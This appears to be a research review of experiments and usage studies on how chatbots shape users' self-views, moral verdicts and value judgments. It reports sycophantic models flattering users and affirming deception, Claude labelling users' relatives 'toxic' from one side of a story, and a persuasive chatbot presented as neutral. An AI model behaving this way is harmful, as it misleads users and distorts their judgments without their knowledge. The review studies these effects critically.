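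*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence on self-image, from three experiments with 3,285 people in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the designs in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, one with a chatbot instructed to validate their view, one with a chatbot that questioned it, and one with a chatbot that had no special instructions. A comparison group talked about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment used GPT-5 and the topics of abortion, immigration and healthcare.

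People who had talked to the sycophantic chatbots became more extreme and more certain in their opinions. They were also more likely to rate themselves above average on several desirable traits. The conversations were about politics, so the chatbots had no particular reason to comment on these traits. Hearing that they were right about a political issue such as guns seems to have been enough to make people think better of themselves in general.

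The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three models, tested two parts of sycophancy separately: presenting one-sided facts and validating the user. Some chatbots supplied facts, while others only validated or disagreed. One-sided facts accounted for most of the change in people's opinions, while validation accounted for most of their enjoyment. Because that result concerns opinions, it doesn't show which part inflated people's views of themselves.

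Participants also tended to see the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. This makes flattery hard to guard against, because people are most likely to discount a source when they think it is biased. The rise in self-ratings can't reflect anything participants learned about themselves, because a short chat about gun control gives nobody evidence that they are kinder or cleverer than average. The higher ratings may still be accurate for some people.

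Flattery may also have contributed to Li and colleagues' results. They searched the 1,919 exchanges in their experiment for the 20 traits and found an explicit mention in only 13, which makes it unlikely that GPT-4o changed people's ratings by calling them generous or loyal. But a reply such as "What an amazing achievement!" could still make people think better of themselves without naming any of the traits.

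Talking to an AI can change how people see their own part in a quarrel. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed what users had done 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when it involved deception or breaking the law. In three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI left participants more convinced that they had been in the right and less willing to take responsibility and repair the relationship. The moral judgment that one was in the right is also a belief about oneself, and many people's picture of themselves as fair or considerate depends on a long series of such judgments.

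The mechanism may be quite simple. Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy* reports that sycophantic replies are less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. If the woman asks whether she is being selfish about the move, a chatbot could reassure her by saying only true things about how hard she has worked. She would then see herself as the reasonable one without having considered how the evening looked to her partner. Participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic replies as better and more trustworthy.

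In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five preregistered studies with 3,075 people. One study extended this research by following a representative American sample for three weeks. Sycophantic AI immediately gave people emotional support and reassurance about their worth ("esteem support"), but over time these people found dealing with others harder and less satisfying. This could affect self-knowledge indirectly, because friends and partners are the people most likely to tell someone that they have been unfair, and anyone who turns to them less often will hear less of this criticism.

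### Weeks of conversation

Two other studies followed people who talked to an AI about personal matters for a month. Fan and Liu (2025), in *Co-Constructing Meaning with Large Language Models*, studied 16 adults in China with mild to moderate distress. The participants talked with Ernie Bot, a chatbot made by the Chinese company Baidu, twice a week for four weeks. The researchers had set it up to be supportive and encourage reflection. Participants kept diaries, and the researchers interviewed them at the start and two weeks after the last conversation.

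Over the month, participants increasingly talked about their lives in the chatbot's terms. The share of their words that overlapped with the chatbot's rose from 14.8 to 31.6 per cent. Some began to describe their difficulties as "manageable steps", similar to the chatbot's suggestions, or a conflict at work as a chance to practise being assertive. They also used more positive emotion words, and their scores on a questionnaire about finding meaning in difficult experiences rose from 23.8 to 28.4 (d = 0.76).

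These changes could reflect self-knowledge, adopted language or recovery. The study had no comparison group, and people who join a study while distressed often feel better a month later anyway. Participants were also volunteers, who may have expected the chatbot to help. One wrote that typing out worries each week "forced me to organize my thoughts", but everyone in the study was also keeping a diary, which might have had the same effect.

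The rise in shared words is also ambiguous, because two parties who keep discussing the same problems will come to share a vocabulary. Even if people did pick up the chatbot's words, they could have done so without adopting its view of who they are. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, participants who borrowed more of an AI's words did not shift their values more. Fan and Liu report that people who found the chatbot more empathic shared more of its language (r = 0.44, p = 0.04), but with 16 people this correlation is significant only on a one-sided test.

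A much larger French experiment had less hopeful results, although it mainly studied loneliness. In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days, while the rest carried on as usual. The study had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Compared with the other group, the AI group's life satisfaction fell and their depressed mood rose.

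Neither outcome measures self-understanding, nor does anything else in the researchers' *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026). But life satisfaction does involve a judgment about oneself, since people have to decide how well their life is going. The plan also made two opposite predictions about daily reflection. Conversations might help people put their concerns into words and make sense of them, which should raise life satisfaction. Or they might encourage rumination by keeping people's attention on their problems. The results fit the second prediction better, and Fréget told Osmonbekov that he could imagine an AI conversation prolonging rumination or reinforcing grievances in some cases. He was guessing, because the researchers did not measure rumination or read the conversations.

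The changes may also have been small. According to the plan, even 8,000 participants would be enough to detect a d of about 0.06, well below a small effect, so the decline could be statistically reliable but too small for people to notice. A lower score also may not mean that people understood themselves less well. Someone who thinks about their life every day for a month may realise that they are unhappy in their job and give a gloomier but more accurate answer than before. Participants generally found the conversations pleasant, so asking whether they enjoyed talking to the AI would not have revealed the decline.

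## What happens when an AI argues for a moral view

Suppose the woman with the job offer promised her partner that they would stay in their city. If she asks whether it would be wrong to leave, one chatbot might argue that a promise binds her even when breaking it would do more good, and another that she should do whatever leaves everyone best off. Both would be directive AI, which tries to move a user towards a given view. The thinking partners that Rahman and colleagues tested had instructions not to do this.

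This kind of argument could change her verdict on whether leaving would be wrong. It could also change a general moral leaning, such as a tendency to settle many cases by rules or by consequences. Her values are separate from both, so she might decide that promises bind less strictly than she thought and still care as much as ever about her partner and about being trustworthy.

In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), younger and older adults judged two dilemmas about a runaway trolley that will kill five people. In one, somebody can switch it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the other, somebody can stop it by pushing a person off a footbridge. After receiving an AI-written counterargument, 32 per cent of participants reversed their verdict on the switch and 37 per cent on the footbridge. Nobody received a counterargument from a human, so the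 experiment can't show whether it mattered that the argument came from an AI.

Some people would have changed their answers anyway. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 adults to rate six such dilemmas twice, about a week apart, without trying to persuade them. Almost half of the ratings changed, by nearly two points on average on a seven-point scale, and 14 per cent crossed the midpoint. When 241 of these people answered a third time, most of the changes had not lasted, and people who had changed an answer once were more likely to change it again. Only 16 per cent said that thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them had changed their mind about any of them. Most of this movement looks like noise. In the footbridge dilemma, 10 per cent crossed the midpoint, compared with the 37 per cent who reversed after the AI's counterargument, so the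 counterargument probably had an effect. But a single reversed verdict is weak evidence of a person's general leaning, and weaker evidence of their values.

Two experiments from April 2026 followed up with participants two weeks after they had talked to a directive chatbot. One measured moral leanings, and the other measured verdicts on eight short cases, although its title refers to moral values. Neither used a values questionnaire.

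### Separating rules from outcomes

Deontology is the view that morality consists in following rules, and utilitarianism is the view that it consists in producing the best overall outcome. Psychologists used to measure which view people leaned toward by counting how often they accepted harming one person to save several. This method puts both leanings on a single scale, so someone who cares more about rules automatically seems to care less about outcomes.

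The process dissociation method scores people's leanings toward rules and toward outcomes separately by adding a second kind of dilemma. Ludwig, Reisenzein and Hiemisch (2020), in *Effects of Instrumentality and Personal Force on Deontological and Utilitarian Inclinations*, explain it with a car accident. A mother carrying a child falls in front of your car, and you can avoid them only by swerving into an old woman. A rule against causing harm forbids swerving, but swerving saves two people and kills one, so rules and outcomes conflict. In the other version, a group of children is standing where the old woman was, so swerving is wrong by both standards.

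The method assumes that outcomes decide a person's answer with probability U. If they don't, the rule against harm decides it with probability D, and otherwise the person accepts the harm. Where rules and outcomes agree, the person can reject the harm for either reason. Where they conflict, only the rule leads to rejection:

rejects harm when they agree = U + (1 − U) × D

rejects harm when they conflict = (1 − U) × D

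Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, the outcome-based score. Dividing the second line by (1 − U) gives D, the rule-based score. If someone rejects harm in 90 per cent of cases where rules and outcomes agree and 60 per cent of cases where they conflict, the outcome-based score is 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and the rule-based score is 0.6 / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.86.

| | Rejects harm when rules and outcomes agree | Rejects harm when they conflict | Outcome-based score (U) | Rule-based score (D) |
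|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Person B | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.60 |
| Person C | 100% | 60% | 0.40 | 1.00 |

All three people give the same share of rejections when rules and outcomes conflict, so the old method would score them the same. But B ignores outcomes, and C scores higher than A on both leanings.

The scores describe patterns of answers, and Ludwig and colleagues stress that a person can score high on either one without being committed to the philosophy it is named after. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, points out a particular weakness in the rule-based score. Every dilemma asks whether a harmful action is acceptable, and none describes a rule that requires someone to act. A person who dislikes intervening in anything therefore gets the same high score as one who takes moral rules seriously.

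The outcome-based score doesn't measure concern for others either. Across six studies that used a more refined method, people who said they cared equally about everyone's well-being were not detectably more sensitive to consequences in dilemmas (r = −0.07). So someone could move towards outcome-based answers without giving more weight to universalism, the closest of Schwartz's values.

### Two chatbots with opposite ethics

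Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o, one that argued from rules and one that argued from outcomes. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. Rules and outcomes agreed in ten of the dilemmas and conflicted in the other ten. A week later, participants discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, chosen at random, and then judged it again. Each person had about 50 exchanges with the chatbot. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 dilemmas alone again.

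The table shows the average scores. Zero is the average for the whole experiment, and 1 is one standard deviation above it.

| | Before | Straight after each discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based score, rule-based chatbot | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Outcome-based score, rule-based chatbot | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
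| Outcome-based score, outcome-based chatbot | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

Each chatbot raised the score that matched its ethics and had no significant effect on the other score. Right after the discussions, the groups differed by d = 0.90 on the rule-based score and d = 0.98 on the outcome-based score, both large effects. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73.

Participants were randomly assigned to chatbots and the groups started out almost level, so ordinary fluctuation in people's answers is a poor explanation for these gaps. This is good evidence that a directive chatbot can change moral judgments for at least two weeks. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, which fits the outcome-based score better than the rule-based one, where the gap shrank by about two-fifths. They also suggest that the change in outcome-based leanings lasts longer, since only the decline in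 the rule-based score was statistically significant. That is weak evidence, because the two declines were similar in size (0.23 and 0.16) and the researchers did not test whether one was larger than the other.

They take the persistence as a sign that people had internalised the arguments and weren't just going along with the chatbot. But the change would also be expected to persist if people remembered their answers. Everyone had discussed the 20 dilemmas and settled on a verdict for each, then saw the same 20 again two weeks later. Because the follow-up included no new dilemmas, the experiment can't show whether people's general leaning had changed or only their verdicts on those 20.

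The second experiment, which had 274 American participants and no follow-up, added a control group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, people who had talked to the rule-based chatbot had higher rule-based scores (d = 0.77) and lower outcome-based scores (d = −0.75). The outcome-based chatbot raised outcome-based scores (d = 0.67) and had little effect on rule-based scores. The control group didn't discuss the dilemmas with anyone, so part of these differences could come from spending longer on each case. But extra thought alone can't explain why the two chatbots moved people in different directions.

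Participants then rated 11 policies that their local government was supposedly considering, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private guns, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. The chatbots had not discussed any of these policies. Lyu and colleagues calculated each chatbot's indirect effect on the ratings, meaning the part that came through changes in people's moral scores. By raising the rule-based score, the rule-based chatbot lowered people's willingness to vote for all 11 policies and their agreement with ten of them. The largest indirect effect on agreement, for abortion rights, was about half a point on a seven-point scale. The outcome-based chatbot had no significant indirect effect on any policy through the outcome-based score.

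This is the only sign in either experiment that the change spread beyond the cases people had discussed. However, an indirect effect can be significant even when two groups' average ratings hardly differ, because other effects may cancel it out. The indirect effect also relies on a correlation between moral scores and policy ratings, and the researchers did not randomly assign the scores.

The pattern is also odd if people had become more attached to moral rules, because few rules count equally against torture, assisted dying and military service. But all 11 policies were new, so rejecting them meant leaving things as they were. Lyu and colleagues predicted this, arguing that rule-based thinking makes people wary of doing harm through their own actions, and so wary of endorsing change. Given the weakness of the rule-based score, however, people may just have become more reluctant to approve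 of any action after a long session with a chatbot that kept objecting to it. Dilemmas in which a rule requires someone to act would help to separate these explanations.

### Pushing people away from their first answer

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used much shorter conversations. In a laboratory in Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated eight minor wrongs, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). After each rating, they talked to a chatbot for five minutes and rated the same case again. The chatbot discussed the case and tried to change the rating in four rounds, and chatted about something unrelated, such as whether cats or dogs make better pets, in the other four. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight cases again.

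The direction in which the chatbot argued depended on each person's first rating. If the rating was above 5, the chatbot argued for leniency, for example by bringing up the pressure the person in the story was under. If it was below 5, the chatbot argued for strictness, for example by emphasizing foreseeable harm. If it was exactly 5, the direction was random. Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued and were still shifted two weeks later.

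Regression to the mean is a serious problem for this design. Suppose a man's rating of the manager varies from day to day between 5 and 8. If he answers 8 today, his next answer will probably be lower, even if no one tries to persuade him. The chatbot also pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, so persuasion and chance would have moved the ratings in the same direction.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If two ratings of the same case correlate at r, the best guess for the second rating is

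average + r × (first rating − average)

In the study by Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, r was 0.66. The average first rating in the Hong Kong experiment was about 6. For a first rating of 7.48, the formula gives a second rating of 6 + 0.66 × 1.48, or about 7.0, without any persuasion.

| | First rating | After five minutes | Two weeks later | Expected after two weeks from chance alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
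| Pushed towards leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 | about 7.0 |
| Pushed towards strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 | about 4.1 |

On these assumptions, regression to the mean would account for roughly three-quarters of the lasting shift towards leniency and two-thirds of the shift towards strictness. The true shares could be quite different, because the correlation was measured with other dilemmas and another scale, over a gap of one week. Still, the calculation shows that the effect is too large to ignore.

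The unrelated chats don't solve the problem as they stand. Average ratings in those rounds hardly changed (5.58, then 5.55, then 5.38), but they combine high first ratings, which chance would lower, with low ones, which it would raise. Teng and colleagues' overall persuasion index was higher for the persuasive chatbot than for the unrelated chats even after two weeks (p = 0.043). However, the index counted any movement in the direction of the push as positive for the persuasive chatbot, but only a rise as positive for the unrelated chats. Chance would therefore increase the index for the persuasive chatbot and largely cancel out for the unrelated chats.

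In their supplement, Teng and colleagues address this objection by splitting the ratings from the unrelated chats into those that began above 5 and those that began below it. Neither group changed significantly within the five minutes, while the ratings the chatbot had tried to shift did. This is a convincing answer for the immediate effect, because people remember what they said five minutes ago, which leaves little room for their ratings to change by chance.

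To measure change over the next two weeks, Teng and colleagues compared the second rating with the third. High ratings from the unrelated chats fell significantly (p = 0.005), which they attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed where they were, so the researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted.

But the result could also mean that the persuasion wore off. As the chatbot's influence faded, the lowered ratings would have drifted back up, but chance would have pulled them down over the same two weeks, and the two could have cancelled out. Meanwhile, the ratings from the unrelated chats were falling towards them. Testing this requires checking whether the ratings the chatbot tried to change moved further between the first and last measurements than other ratings that started at a similar level. Teng and colleagues have the data for this comparison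 but do not report it. Without it, their experiment is good evidence that the change lasts five minutes but weak evidence that it lasts two weeks. They also describe the effect as growing over time, but none of the differences between the second and third ratings was significant.

Even the immediate effect may not be entirely due to the chatbot arguing for one side. Enríquez found that people with extreme opinions became more moderate after spelling out their own arguments to a chatbot that supplied none. In the Hong Kong study, the chatbot always pushed people away from whichever end of the scale they had started nearer to, so an even-handed talk about the case might have moved them the same way. A comparison with neutral discussions of the same cases would show how much the one-sided arguments added. Better still, the researchers could have randomly chosen whether the chatbot argued for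 leniency or strictness, which would have accounted for both chance and moderation.

Participants also rated how much they liked each chatbot and how convincing they found it. The persuasive chatbot and the one that made small talk did not differ significantly on either measure. This suggests that trying to persuade people need not make a chatbot less likable, so users can't rely on dislike to alert them to persuasion. The ratings don't support Teng and colleagues' further inference that people did not notice the influence, because nobody asked participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds, and a person can notice that and still like it.

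Participants also rated how severely the wrongdoer should be punished, and the effects on these ratings were inconsistent. Overall, the persuasive chatbot had a modest immediate effect, which had disappeared two weeks later (p = 0.62). Someone who now thinks an act is much less wrong would normally want a milder punishment for it. Teng and colleagues point out that their instructions targeted only the immorality ratings and that punishment is a separate judgment. Even so, a shift in how wrong people think an act is, with little change in the punishment they want, falls well short of a change in values.

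### Why some changes last and others fade

In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, the shift towards personal focus was no longer detectable by the next task, about six minutes later. Other experiments with directive AI generally found that some of the effect lasted for weeks. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect on British adults remained a month after GPT-4o had argued for a political position. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla had some Americans discuss social media with a chatbot that presented it favourably and others with a balanced one. Three weeks later, the difference between the two groups' opinions had shrunk from 0.168 to 0.101 standard deviations.

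Some directive conversations have little lasting effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including professional fundraisers for a children's charity. When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, about 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. In the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

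| | What people answered | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities, with new questions | About six minutes | None detectable |
| Lyu and colleagues | The same 20 dilemmas | Two weeks | 59% (rules), 74% (outcomes) |
| Velez and colleagues | Opinions of social media | Three weeks | 60% |
| *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* | Political opinions | One month | 36–42% |

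The experiments on directive and non-directive AI differ in several ways besides directiveness, any of which could explain why changes in people appeared to last weeks with directive AI and minutes with non-directive AI.

An argument may have a lasting effect because people can remember it. A participant who has heard that the manager was under pressure from her family can recall this two weeks later and reach the same verdict again. The thinking partners didn't argue for any view, so participants had less to recall. Rahman and colleagues attribute their own result to a change in salience, which weakens with time.

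How lasting the effects of a conversation appear may depend as much on the questions researchers ask afterward as on the conversation itself. Lyu and colleagues and Teng and colleagues asked people to judge the same cases they had discussed, so participants could repeat an earlier answer without holding a lasting view. Rahman and colleagues prevented this by giving everyone a new dilemma and new portraits each time, which made their experiment a much harder test of whether the effects lasted. If they had asked about the original dilemma again, they might have found that people stuck to their advice.

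The persuasion also differed in strength. Discussing 20 dilemmas with a chatbot that gives the same kind of reason every time is closer to a course of instruction than to a ten-minute talk about one stranger's problem. Finally, changes in verdicts may last longer than changes in value priorities. People can remember a conclusion about a particular case, while the weight they give to achievement over benevolence depends more on what is on their mind when they answer.

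One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly assign people to a chatbot that argues from rules, one that argues from outcomes, one that discusses the same dilemmas without taking sides, or an unrelated chat of the same length. Before the conversation, everyone would judge dilemmas and fill in half of the portrait questionnaire. Two weeks after it, they would judge some dilemmas they had discussed and some they hadn't, and answer both portraits they had already seen and new ones. They would then write down the arguments they remembered.

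| If the reason is that … | … then two weeks later |
|---|---|
| people remember the arguments | the change is largest among those who can restate them, and extends to new dilemmas where they apply |
| people repeat their earlier answers | the change appears in the old dilemmas and portraits but not in the new ones |
| directive chatbots push harder | their effects last on every measure, while those of the neutral chatbot fade |
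| verdicts hold a change better than value priorities do | verdicts stay changed and value priorities return, whichever chatbot people used |

Several of these could be true at once. The experiment would need about 175 people in each of two groups to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of d = 0.3. None of the existing moral experiments had groups that large.

### From persuasive chatbots to ordinary assistants

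The woman with the job offer will probably ask an ordinary assistant about her promise, and its developer is unlikely to have told it to defend one moral theory. Lyu and colleagues nevertheless warn that developers who give a model moral principles to make it behave well could unintentionally spread those principles among its users. Their experiments show that this could happen if the model argues from the same principles in every conversation. But an assistant can follow a rule, such as not deceiving anyone, without arguing that users should live by it, and neither experiment tested such an assistant.

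Evidence from everyday use suggests that the effects would usually be much smaller than in the laboratory. Velez and colleagues built an assistant with web search and other common features and recruited 3,160 American voters to use it for three months. For the last eight weeks, some participants had a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. Their opinions moved by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, which is barely detectable. Other participants had a single openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end, and their opinions moved by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much.

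This experiment avoided the problem in the Hong Kong one because Velez and colleagues also scored the control group by how far people moved away from their original view, so regression to the mean affected both groups equally. Weekly surveys showed no sign that the effect built up over the eight weeks.

Lack of opportunity was the main reason for the small effect, but not the only one. Although participants were paid to have at least ten conversations a week, and the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40 per cent of those with the persuasive version never had a conversation in which it mentioned basic income. Even if all of the effect came from the other 60 per cent, it averaged only about 0.057 standard deviations among them (0.034 / 0.6), less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. A passing remark seems to persuade far less than a discussion devoted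 to the subject.

When someone brings a moral question to a chatbot, the first obstacle is absent because the conversation is about that question from the start. The woman is asking about her promise, so anything one-sided in the reply bears directly on her decision. In this respect, her situation is closer to the open conversation, except that no developer has chosen the conclusion.

In their instructions, Teng and colleagues described their persuasive chatbot as an "empathetic ethics dialogue coach with neutral position". It first asked people to restate the case and give their reasons, then raised considerations from one side, mostly as questions, without revealing its aim. To a user, it would look much like a reflective, Socratic chatbot. An ordinary assistant whose questions leaned one way could have some of the same immediate effect on a user's verdict, even if nobody intended it. The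 size of that effect is unknown, because no experiment has yet compared a deliberately one-sided chatbot with an ordinary assistant on the same moral questions and followed people afterwards.

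## When people hand their value judgments to an AI

The woman with the job offer could skip the arguments and just ask a chatbot whether it is selfish of her to go. Her question calls for a value judgment, which is a judgment about what is good, right or more important. She delegates this judgment if she accepts the chatbot's answer without checking it against her own view. Experiments on persuasion can't show how often people do this, because the researchers chose the topics. AI companies can look at conversations that people start themselves.

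### Facts, second opinions and verdicts

If the woman asks how much tax she would pay on the new salary, she is asking for a fact and still has to decide how much the money matters. If she asks what the chatbot thinks of her reasons and then argues with its reply, she is getting a second opinion. The wording of a request often doesn't show whether someone is delegating, since a person who asks "What do you think?" may go on to discuss the answer or may simply adopt it.

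Relying on someone else's judgment can also be reasonable. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, point out that children appropriately follow their parents' guidance and that patients depend on doctors, who control their prescriptions and much of what they understand about their own health. A doctor could use this position to override a patient's wishes, but doesn't have to. A chatbot may likewise know more than the woman about employment contracts. But it is much less able to judge how much her relationship should count, because it knows about her partner only from what she tells it.

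Sharma and colleagues, using Schwartz's definition of values, call a value judgment inauthentic if it doesn't fit the person's own values. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives the example of a person deciding whether to quit their job. After talking to Claude, they give more weight to titles or pay than to creative fulfilment, although they really value fulfilment. This could be a passing shift in priorities or part of a lasting displacement of their values. The definition assumes that we can tell which values are a person's own.

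The researchers' instructions for spotting such cases include a useful test of whether the AI brings in a value that the user has not endorsed. If the chatbot tells the woman to take the job because she has said she wants to be good at something difficult, it is applying her value, but if its reason is that the job pays more, it is assuming that pay should come first. The test works less well late in a conversation, because she may have said that her career comes first only after ten minutes of talking about it, and this would still count as her own value.

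### How many people ask for guidance

The most detailed recent figures come from Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026). The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. In about 38,000 of these, or 6 per cent, people asked what they should do in their own lives. This count excludes requests for facts or general opinions. The four largest categories were health and wellness (27 per cent), careers (26 per cent), relationships (12 per cent) and personal finance (11 per cent). Ethics was a separate, smaller category, but a question about a career can also be a moral one.

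Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 American adults in February 2026 how they used chatbots, and one in ten said they used them for emotional support. Among adults under 30, it was one in five (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026). These figures don't show how many people seek moral advice, since someone can want emotional support without wanting a moral judgment, or the reverse.

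People can ask an AI for guidance without delegating the decision to it. In Anthropic's sample, 22 per cent mentioned also consulting family, friends, professionals or other sources, and others may have too without saying so. Still, the AI's advice probably influences what people decide. Anthropic cites a study by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which found that people were very likely to follow an AI's guidance even when the stakes were high.

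### Rating 1.5 million conversations

Sharma and colleagues searched a random sample of 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, from 12 to 19 December 2025, for cases in which people might have handed over their value judgments. About six in ten of the conversations used Claude Sonnet 4.5, now an old model. Two of the four researchers, including the lead author, worked at Anthropic, which develops Claude, so this was largely a company studying its own product with its own models.

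A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first screened out conversations with little bearing on the question, such as requests for help with code, and those in which the user had harmful aims. This left about 110,000, or 7 per cent of the sample. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. It also summarised what the user and the AI had done. A program grouped similar summaries, and a language model described each group. To protect users' privacy, the researchers read these descriptions instead of the conversations.

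The ratings had four levels. The table gives those for value judgments, with examples from the instructions to the rating model.

| Level | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI helps the user work out their own view | A user torn about confronting a friend asks "What do you think?", and the AI asks what matters most to them in the friendship |
| Mild | The user occasionally asks for a verdict but keeps the final say | A user who stopped replying to someone after three dates asks "Was I wrong?", and the AI says yes |
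| Moderate | The user regularly asks for verdicts, or the AI gives a very confident one on a major decision | Over eight messages about a sister's wedding, a user asks "Am I being selfish?" and "Should I feel guilty?" |
| Severe | The user treats the AI's judgment as better than their own | A user asks "Do you think I'm a good person?" more than 40 times |

The level depends on the AI's reply as well as the request. If someone asks once whether to study art, or engineering as their parents want, and the AI firmly sides with the parents, the exchange counts as moderate. It would probably count as none if the AI instead asked what the person cared about. The mild level includes some fairly harmless behaviour, such as asking eight times whether to buy a Honda or a Toyota, so the moderate and severe levels are more informative.

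To check the ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, three for the kinds of distortion and four for risk factors such as distress or treating the AI as an authority. Opus gave the same rating 74 per cent of the time and came within one level 96 per cent of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement, because on a four-level scale a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

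The check also provides little evidence about false alarms. The researchers deliberately included many conversations that looked severe, but only about 700 of the 110,000 screened conversations were rated severe for value judgments. If Opus wrongly gave that rating to 1 in 300 screened conversations, about half of the 700 would be mistakes, and a check of 50 conversations could not detect this. In a separate test, the screening also threw out about 12 per cent of the conversations that should have counted as moderate or severe for at least one kind of distortion.

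Anthropic has an interest in making its product look good, and outsiders can't check the ratings against the conversations. But the results are unflattering, and the method may exaggerate problems. Anthropic warns in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that the cluster descriptions its tool produces sometimes "assume the worst", partly because the tool's instructions slightly favour clear accounts of harmful behaviour. Sharma and colleagues have published their own instructions, so other companies could run the same analysis on their chatbots.

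### Asking "am I wrong?"

About 1 in 2,100 conversations had severe potential for distorting value judgments, compared with 1 in 1,300 for beliefs and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Including moderate cases, the total for value judgments was 7,883 conversations, or about 1 in 190. At a rate of 1 in 2,100, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 48,000 severe cases, although other companies' chatbots may behave differently.

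About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for at least one of the three kinds of distortion, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The 8 per cent includes false beliefs and messages the AI wrote for people to send, as well as value judgments.

In the 7,883 conversations, users nearly always asked for the verdict, with questions like "am I wrong?" or "who is right?", and they seldom objected to the answer. The most common verdicts were about character, usually that of someone in the user's life. Claude called partners, parents and colleagues "toxic", "manipulative" or "narcissistic" although it had heard only the user's side. It also told people what they deserved and what they should do. The description of one cluster, about family conflicts, paraphrases users as saying "you're better at the moral math".

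A judgment about someone's character can lead a person to resolve a conflict between values without weighing them. Suppose the woman describes an argument about the move and the chatbot concludes that her partner is controlling. Her partner's wish to stay now looks like an attempt to control her, so she has less reason to take it seriously. She might take the job without deciding that her career matters more to her than the relationship.

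One cluster, which covers personal choices such as spending, dating and career paths, comes closer to a change in values. According to its description, users frequently adopted the AI's prescriptions as their own standards. This could be displacement, but a language model wrote the description, which would also fit users who had simply received good advice.

The researchers' definition partly explains why users rarely objected. Their instructions counted people who kept questioning the AI as clarifying their own values, so those conversations were less likely to reach the higher levels. Anthropic's later study of guidance did not select conversations this way, and people pushed back in 21 per cent of its conversations about relationships and an average of 15 per cent in other areas.

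Pushing back doesn't always protect people from a one-sided answer either. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the guidance conversations in which users pushed back, compared with 9 per cent of those in which they didn't. If the woman objects to a reply that takes her partner's side, the chatbot may switch to hers. Her own opinion would then seem to have independent support, which could make her think better of herself and end her deliberation early.

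Severe and moderate ratings were also more common among users who were in distress, depended on the AI or treated it as an authority. These links are plausible, but the same model made all the ratings from the same transcript, and some of the scales overlap. For example, a user who tells the AI they trust its judgment more than their own meets criteria for both delegating value judgments and treating the AI as an authority.

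### No confirmed case of a distorted value judgment

In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, Sharma and colleagues found no confirmed case in which the AI had distorted a user's value judgment. They did find signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. In the cases involving actions, people had typically sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, and they later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

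A value judgment counted only if the user adopted a moral stance from the AI, then rejected it and blamed the AI, all within one conversation. People can easily regret sending a message while the chat is still open, because the recipient may reply within minutes. But the woman might not question how she weighed her career until she has lived in the new city for a year, and she would be unlikely to reopen the old conversation to say so.

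If the AI had completely replaced one of a user's values, she would report no regrets, because she would judge her decision by the new value. She might even say she felt relieved or saw things more clearly, which the instructions list as a sign of genuine development. The method can detect only people who still hold enough of their old values to object, so finding none is weak evidence that such distortion is rare.

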